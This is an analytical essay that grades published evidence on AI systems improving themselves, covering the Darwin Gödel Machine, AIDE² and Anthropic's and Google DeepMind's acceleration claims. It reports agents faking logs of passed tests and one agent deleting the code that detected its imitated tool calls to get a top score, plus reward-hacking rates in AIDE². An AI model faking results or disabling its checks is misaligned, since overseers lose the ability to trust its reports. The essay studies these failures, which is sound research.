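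| Compounding | Swap tests of at least three successive improvers from a common start | Scale chosen in advance, total cost, margin of error | |

*Part 3: the possible grades*

- Supported: the experiment has everything in the row, the margin of error excludes zero, and a gain large enough to matter is plausible.
- Weakly supported: the result is positive and the essential part is present, but something else in the row is missing. Name what is missing.
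- Inconclusive: the margin of error includes both zero and a gain large enough to matter.
- Contradicted: the margin of error excludes any gain large enough to matter.
- Untested: no experiment has the essential part.

*Part 4: rules for missing and inconclusive results*

1. If the source doesn't report a test, write "untested". A missing test is not a failed test.
2. If the source reports a test but omits a detail, such as whether the budgets matched, treat that detail as missing until the authors supply it.
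3. Record an inconclusive result with its margin of error. Don't change it to "untested" or "contradicted".
4. Base each grade on one experiment that meets the requirements. Don't fill a gap with evidence from another experiment.
5. Count runs that crashed or that the researchers stopped early. If the source doesn't say how many runs they started, repeatability can be at most "weakly supported".
6. If two sound experiments disagree, report both and write "inconclusive" unless a difference in their conditions explains the results.
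7. If the graders disagree, ask a third person to decide from the source, and keep a record of the disagreement.
8. Don't combine the grades into a total. If there is room for only one, give the grade for the claim that the speaker made.

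## Two published systems graded step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both rewrite an agent's code over many rounds while the language model inside it stays the same. Their developers published enough detail for an outsider to fill in the grading form for each system. The developers also ran the tests themselves, a fact that belongs in the first part of the form.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

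Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent, which had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. ICLR, a leading AI conference, published *Darwin Gödel Machine* in 2026. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. Each new agent comes about in four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
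2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and takes further tests.

A child can stay in the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The chance that the system picks a particular agent as a parent is proportional to

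w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. The weaker agent is about ten times less likely to become a parent, but it still has a chance. This mattered in the SWE-bench run, where the ancestry of the best agent includes two versions that scored lower than their own parents.

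The code is public, and the published changes show that agents rewrote themselves. For example, one version gained a tool that replaces a chosen passage instead of a whole file, and later agents inherited it. But only part of the improver can change. The rules of the archive are fixed, and so is o1, the model that supplies the idea for each feature. The evolving agents only implement those ideas.

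### Which tasks guided selection

The best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. This is a development score, because the system used the same tasks to test agents during development. It tested working agents on 60 tasks, then gave 140 more to any agent that solved over 40% and ranked in the top two. The tasks are also a narrow sample, since 153 of the 200 come from one software project, Django.

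The o1 model also saw the benchmark's hidden tests for the tasks it diagnosed. Zhang and colleagues read the agents' changes and found no sign of answers written for particular tests. That makes outright cheating unlikely, but the features could still suit these tasks better than others.

On Polyglot, the best agent's score on the 50 selection tasks rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark of 225 problems, which includes those 50, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If each agent scored the same on the 50 tasks in both evaluations, the score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%, a gain of about 14 points compared with 24 on the selection tasks.

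Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved agents to other benchmarks and models:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent on all of Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same 200 tasks | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent running o3-mini, same 200 tasks | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
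| Polyglot agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first row is the best evidence for the product claim, because that agent was selected without using Polyglot. The gain is 14.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 22 if the two results are independent. The second row shows a gain of nine tasks out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

The other rows test whether the changes help when a different model runs the agent. The SWE-bench agent did much better than the original with both new models, although it was tested on tasks that had guided its selection. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, gained only about three problems out of 225 with either Claude model. Those gains are too small to show that the improvements carry over between models, although Zhang and colleagues count them, like the SWE-bench results,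 as evidence that they do.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Some of the evolved agents make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Doing the same might help the original agent just as much. The product claim is weakly supported because the original and evolved agents had different budgets.

### Runs with a part removed

To see what each part of the process contributed, Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with one part changed:

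| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent continues | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change affected every later version. Self-modification seems to help too, but the evidence for it is weaker. The difference on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, and the full system also had a larger budget. Its SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run in which the original agent wrote every change.

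Much of that difference probably went into testing. About 41 of the full system's 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 in the cheaper run. At the published rate of $350 for 60 tasks, testing 41 agents costs about $14,000 and testing 26 costs about $9,000. A fair comparison would have spent another $12,000 on the cheaper run, although that run had stopped improving early and the extra money might not have helped.

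Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% (19, 21 and 21 of 50 tasks) would give these figures, so the results almost certainly come from the 50 selection tasks. Luck in choosing the best of 80 agents could add about 12 points on so few tasks, less than half the average gain of 27, so all three runs probably produced real improvements. But repeatability is still untested under the form, which requires audited runs, because these are development scores.

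### Whether the agents became better improvers

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's summary of its own system, makes the stronger claim that the system's better performance on coding tasks "means it has also gotten better at improving itself", because self-modification is a coding task.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question this link in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They studied coding agents of the same kind and found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, so a high-scoring agent may produce weak descendants.

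The run in which the original agent wrote every change is inconclusive, because the frozen and changing improvers worked on different agents. The full system produced more working agents, which may mean that evolved agents edit code more reliably. But the version without an archive also produced only 26, even though its agents rewrote themselves too.

### Invented test logs

During the experiments, an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that every test had passed when it had run no tests. Sakana AI explains that the log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed. The fake logs could not raise a benchmark score directly, because the benchmark's own tests determined whether a task was solved.

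Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix the problem. Their software added markers to the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a real but partial fix. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the software could no longer detect imitated calls.

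The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's changes. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agents, which cheated this way more often when the code was visible. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the cheating agent as the best.

### A second reading and the grades

Li and colleagues assessed the same published results in June 2026 and reached a more favorable verdict. They set four criteria for "recursive self-design":

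- people can inspect and modify the system;
- an AI proposes the changes;
- feedback influences which versions survive;
- surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

They rated the Darwin Gödel Machine "Full" on all four, higher than the other three systems, and called it the most direct evidence reported so far.

Their rating is compatible with much lower grades for the five claims, because the four criteria mostly describe how a process works, and a system could meet them all without improving. Li and colleagues also argue that the weaker results of the reduced versions point to a truly recursive process, but they did not rerun the experiments, so the unequal budgets and the lack of a common starting system still limit that argument.

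| Claim | Grade for the Darwin Gödel Machine | Cheapest experiment that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | Weakly supported: budgets did not match | Give the original agent extra attempts on Polyglot, with the same method of choosing among them, until it costs as much as the SWE-bench agent |
| Accumulation | Untested: scores during the run are development scores | Run four saved agents from different rounds of the SWE-bench run on Polyglot |
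| Repeatability | Untested: the three runs have only development scores | Run the three final Polyglot agents on problems that no run used for selection |
| Better improver | Untested: no common starting system | Have the original and final agents write the same 20 features into copies of the original, then test the 40 results on 60 unused Polyglot problems |
| Compounding | Untested | Repeat that swap test with agents from at least three successive stages |

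These experiments are cheap because they use saved agents and Polyglot, where 60 tasks cost about $5 with o3-mini and the whole benchmark costs about $19. Testing the 40 agents in the swap test would cost about $200, plus writing the features. The software already lets one agent modify another's code, since the run with a fixed improver needed this.

### AIDE² and its two loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Weco AI, September 2026) describes AIDE², a system with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model. The agent sees a public score for each attempt and continues until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.

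In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs each rewritten version on a set of tasks and averages its private scores into a grade. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version replaces the old one, and the next rewrite starts from it. The tasks cover machine learning, puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of agent harnesses.

The outer agent in the main run was AIDE-human, a commercial research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents it was improving ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. AIDE-human stayed the same throughout, so the main run shows one agent improving another of similar design, rather than an agent improving itself. Only a later test had one of the improved agents rewrite a copy of itself.

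### Accepted rewrites and the role of noise

In the main run, which took eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 for the original agent, AIDE-0, to 0.778 for the version from step 85, AIDE-85. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Seven successive improvements don't prove steady progress, because noise alone could produce them. In the calculation by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 99 useless proposals led to 4.2 acceptances on average, close to the three runs' average of 4.3. Under the same assumptions, noise alone would lead to seven or more acceptances in about 11% of runs, and at least one of three runs would reach seven about 30% of the time.

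Noise could therefore explain the counts, but this does not show that the rewrites were useless, because a process that found a few large improvements might accept the same number. The comparison is also approximate, because some proposals were too faulty to grade, which lowers the number of acceptances expected from noise.

The rise in the grade has a similar problem. If random error in a grade had a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the best of 100 versions would add about 0.075 on average, which is the whole rise. AIDE-85 also contains a patch that affected its own grading. On one task, the private scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the patch prevents this. The fault was real, but some of the higher grade may come from the patch instead of better research.

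### What the held-out benchmarks add

These doubts about the grade matter less for the product claim, because Weco's researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Lucky grades and the repaired script can't explain a gain on these benchmarks. The researchers compared AIDE-0, AIDE-47 (the version in use about halfway through the run), AIDE-85 and AIDE-human under the same limits.

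| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks and runs per task | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | 10 tasks, 10 runs | AIDE-85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 tasks, 3 runs | AIDE-47 |
| FML-Bench | Research code for machine learning | 18 tasks, 3 runs | AIDE-85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | 1 task, 3 runs | AIDE-47 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE-0 on all four. AIDE-85 also matched or beat AIDE-human on all four, which is more impressive because AIDE-0 was a deliberately simplified version of an older agent.

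The weather task least resembles the tasks used to select the agents. AIDE-47 and AIDE-85 found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting program in all six of their combined runs, while AIDE-0 and AIDE-human found a comparable improvement in at most two of their six. If all four agents were equally likely to find it, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Together with the gains on the other three benchmarks, this result is enough to grade the product claim as supported.

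The audits provide less evidence about accumulation. Scores rose on every benchmark from AIDE-0 to AIDE-47, but from AIDE-47 to AIDE-85 they rose on two and fell on two, so it is unclear whether the second half of the run added anything.

AIDE² also shows how much a single coding decision can affect an evidence tier. Chen, Zhu and Zheng put it in tier E2 because they coded it as having no audits over several rounds. But their rules count audits at scheduled checkpoints, and AIDE-47 could qualify as one. The swap test already meets the other requirement for the top tier, E4, so changing that code would move the study there directly from E2, even though its evidence for accumulation would be just as inconclusive.

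### What changed inside AIDE-85

AIDE-0 always tries to improve its highest-scoring solution. AIDE-85 divides its effort among five strategies and, every five steps, continues from its best solution using a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

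AIDE-85 has a new rule meant to keep it from picking a solution that scored high by luck. When Weco's researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. The rule's code exists and runs, but it fails the last of the four questions about code.

The researchers also checked for reward hacking on a type of task that was not in the selection set. Each agent wrote fast kernels and saw how quickly they ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that trained small models, to see whether the speed-up remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for AIDE-0 to 39% for AIDE-47 and 32% for AIDE-85. AIDE-human's rate was 39%, the same as AIDE-47's.

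With 38 pairs of kernels and training programs, these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. If the pairs were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but they are probably not independent because a kernel can appear in more than one pair. AIDE-85 and AIDE-human differ by only three cases. The result is encouraging, particularly since nobody selected for it, but a larger test could change it.

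### The swap test and the grades

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* tested whether a discovered agent was better at improving agents by putting AIDE-47 and AIDE-human in charge of separate outer loops. Both started by rewriting AIDE-47. Over three 50-step runs each, the final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE-47 in charge and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The runs led by AIDE-47 approached their final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for those led by AIDE-human. The paper treats both comparisons as inconclusive because there were so few runs.

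The near tie is still informative because it gives no sign that AIDE-47 is much worse at this work than an agent that people spent two years developing. But the test didn't include AIDE-0, the starting agent, so it can't show whether the rewriting made the agent a better improver. The scores come from the selection tasks, so the result also lacks an audit.

| Claim | Grade for AIDE² | Cheapest experiment that could raise it |
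|---|---|---|
| Better product | Supported | None needed for this grade |
| Accumulation | Inconclusive: later results were mixed | Run AIDE-47 and AIDE-85 more times on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench |
| Repeatability | Untested: only agents from the main run have held-out scores | Test the final agents of the other two runs on the same four benchmarks |
| Better improver | Inconclusive: no clear difference and no held-out audit | Run many short swap tests with AIDE-0, AIDE-47 and AIDE-human, then audit the results |
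| Compounding | Untested | Add AIDE-85 to those short tests, to compare three successive versions from a common start |

Testing the rewritten agents costs more than writing them, so shorter runs save most of the money. The original swap test used six runs of 50 steps each, 300 steps in total. The same total would allow 15 runs of 20 steps, five for each of the three improvers. These runs would also show whether AIDE-47 really improves agents faster, since that difference appeared in the first 20 steps.

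## Claims by AI companies about their own research

Reruns and swap tests would settle the open questions about AIDE², but nobody can run them on an AI company, where the improving system is made up of people and models. The company can't be restarted from a saved copy, and its staff, computing power and methods change every quarter. The evidence comes instead from work records, surveys and trends. Some of it covers small parts of the work, such as who wrote the code, and some covers the overall result, which is how fast the company's models improve.

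Figures for Anthropic exist at each level:

| Evidence, from parts to whole | Figure for Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | 4 times, later 12 times | March and October 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
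| Rate at which the models improve | 1.9 times the earlier rate | October 2025 to October 2026 |

### Code written and code merged

Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. This count is fairly conservative because it excludes scripts and experimental code, and the company's records omit some of Claude's lines.

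Even an exact count would be weak evidence of how much faster engineers work, partly because people have to check the code. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30% of the week writing code, and Claude now does 80% of that writing. The engineer could work about 1.3 times as fast if checking took no time, but only about 1.1 times as fast if checking a line took half as long as writing it.

Code merged per engineer comes closer to measuring output. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and reached 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

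How much of the eightfold rise could be real? Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, if each line is as valuable as it was before 2025 and standard economic assumptions hold. A simple model shows how such an argument can work. Let a researcher's output be

(code)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

where a is the share of research time that goes into coding. If a is one third and the researcher produces eight times as much code, output doubles, since the cube root of 8 is 2. But if the new lines are worth so much less that eight times the code has only three times the value, output rises by a factor of 1.44. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

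Some of the new code is probably worth less to the company than the old. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic describes them as work that would not have been done otherwise, so the company did not save four years of work. The extra code has also made human review the bottleneck.

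### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about 4 times. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if a fourfold productivity gain were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but a staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. It estimates that even a true fourfold gain would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because progress depends on more than labor.

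According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

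The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Both can be true of the same person, who might finish three tasks in the time one used to take but would have done the most valuable one anyway. Respondents also recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, put it at 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The direction of these answers is more believable than their size.

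Companies can also use surveys to argue that little has changed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of its staff as part of its case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing could have influenced the responses. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

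### Trials with developers

A controlled trial avoids relying on self-assessment by timing the work. In METR's first such trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a second trial later that year, with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, so neither result alone proves a speed-up, but both probably understate it. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that many more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI.

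The people and tasks missing from such a trial are often those that AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not change the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will measure no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR is now redesigning the experiment.

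An easier method is to study coding agents' records. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researchers compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures are better read as upper limits on the gain, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give the agent, including some they would never have done by hand.

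None of these studies timed Anthropic's researchers using its 2026 models, so they can't refute an estimate of 4 or 12 times. But the first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up, which is a good reason not to base a company-wide claim on what staff believe.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. The proposed index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

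Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

The rise is steep, but the same level of automation on the index is compatible with different speed-ups. If the percentages refer to hours, Claude leads 26 of every 100 hours of work, collaborates on 64 and contributes little to 10. If people then spend no time on the work Claude leads and half as long as before on the collaborative work, the 100 hours become 42 and the work goes 2.4 times as fast. If supervising the work Claude leads takes half the original time and collaboration saves only a tenth, about 81 hours remain and the work goes 1.2 times as fast.

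Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model that overrates AI-generated work could raise the index without any change in how work is divided between people and AI.

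Choosing what to investigate is harder for Claude than carrying out an investigation. Anthropic tested its models' ability to choose by showing them real research sessions up to the point where the researcher was about to make a poor choice. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It judged Mythos Preview's step better in 64% of 129 such cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In a separate set of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The first result shows progress between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic selected cases where the researchers had chosen poorly.

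### METR's assessment of the whole company

All the evidence so far concerns parts of Anthropic's work, but from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure all of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked whether the company's models are improving faster than before, how much of any change is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to stop it.

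Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, surveys by team, and data on spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for more uncertainty than this interval does. It estimates that the pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

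Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

The estimated speedup also depends on where the faster period begins. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published trends with different starting points. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares them. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. The second figure depends on a jump over just two months. METR's estimate is much steadier because it uses a year of data and includes more models.

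The index has weaknesses that more data can't fix. Its tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to outside ones. If so, the index would partly reflect that tuning, and an outside group would have to repeat the measurement on tasks Anthropic had never used to check the result.

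The estimate may also be too low. METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in practice.

The acceleration in the index is compatible with much larger gains for individuals, so the polls and the trend can both be right. As an illustration, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 52% of the work and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.9 times.

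### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The concern is reasonable and would apply to almost any useful evidence about self-improvement at a leading company.

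Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and the argument around it, but METR acknowledges that they have to trust it on much of the rest. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about which is correct.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens. Of Ghanem and Al-Bander's three questions about independence, METR probably does worst on the one about evidence, because Anthropic's staff collected the data and did some of the analysis. But METR did publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

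### From a faster trend to its cause

A faster trend is end-to-end evidence that a company's progress has accelerated, but it doesn't show why. The acceleration could come from more computing power, better data, more researchers, a few good human ideas, or AI that does research.

Growth in computing power could also explain the acceleration, but only if training compute had started growing faster. Training compute was already growing before October 2025 and helped produce the earlier trend, so further growth at the same rate would only continue that trend, not make it nearly twice as steep. METR had Anthropic's figures for many areas of training and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

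Other explanations are harder to rule out. METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also warns that it may have given too little weight to non-AI causes, and that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually low.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without AI the pace would be about 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, that multiple would be about 1.2 if the true pace were 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3. The phrase "twice as fast because of AI" therefore overstates METR's central estimate, although the interviews and surveys METR saw are consistent with a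 doubling.

Progress has nearly doubled in speed before without AI systems doing research on this scale, which is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good results. A better training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR found. Part of the newer trend may have a similar cause, since *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the Mythos Preview jump to human research.

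A trend in a company's progress can hide the effect of AI as well as exaggerate it. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed to 0.7 times its old pace without AI. If AI restores the old pace, the trend shows no change, even though progress is more than 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Measuring the effect of AI requires a comparison with the same year without AI, which nobody can observe.

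A company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the others, then compare how much each half improves the next model's training on an agreed measure. This resembles a short swap test, with the old and new models as the competing improvers. Staff would probably accept an older model for a month more readily than no model, which would reduce the problem that spoiled METR's trial. The test would miss slow effects, and ideas would spread between teams, but it would be better evidence of cause than another poll.

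Until someone runs such a test, the trend can't support the claim that each Claude model is a better improver than the one before, let alone that the improvements compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's comparison of two periods does not establish that it compounds. METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data and computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. But its view changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

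### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In the same month, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

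At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite in an interview that The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements may be true. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if it replaces human work or makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. A company can also release models more often, with a smaller improvement in each. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. If the statements do conflict, the measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

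The gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have given its models more research to do, or different research. Google DeepMind may have had tighter limits elsewhere, such as staff time for reviewing work or computing power for experiments. The indexes also contain different tasks and cover different models. Leaving out unreleased models lowers Anthropic's estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7, so that choice could contribute to the gap but would not by itself turn a clear acceleration into a steady trend. And if Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

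Without the underlying data from both companies, outsiders can't tell how much each explanation matters. But AI wrote most of the code at both companies, and only one of them measured an acceleration, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to whether progress has sped up.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Large AI companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model passes certain thresholds. The thresholds for self-improvement require quite different kinds of evidence.

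According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy in effect since July 2026 has a threshold with two conditions. The first is that the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly automated research, not faster growth in computing power or other resources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) separates acceleration from automation.

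| Company | Threshold | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | A measured or forecast trend, and a plausible argument about its cause |
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tests of the model's abilities, or measurements of how much it helps staff |
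| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either a test of ability or a measured trend |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | A measured trend and its cause |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A test of ability on whole projects, with costs |

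Component evidence alone is enough to meet OpenAI's first threshold. Either component or end-to-end evidence is enough to meet the second, and the framework describes the ability as a leading indicator and faster progress as a lagging one. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold can be met only after AI progress has sped up.

Anthropic's threshold is much easier to meet than it looks, because the words "expect" and "plausible" mean that it doesn't require end-to-end proof. The first part requires only a forecast, and the second requires only a reasonable case. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

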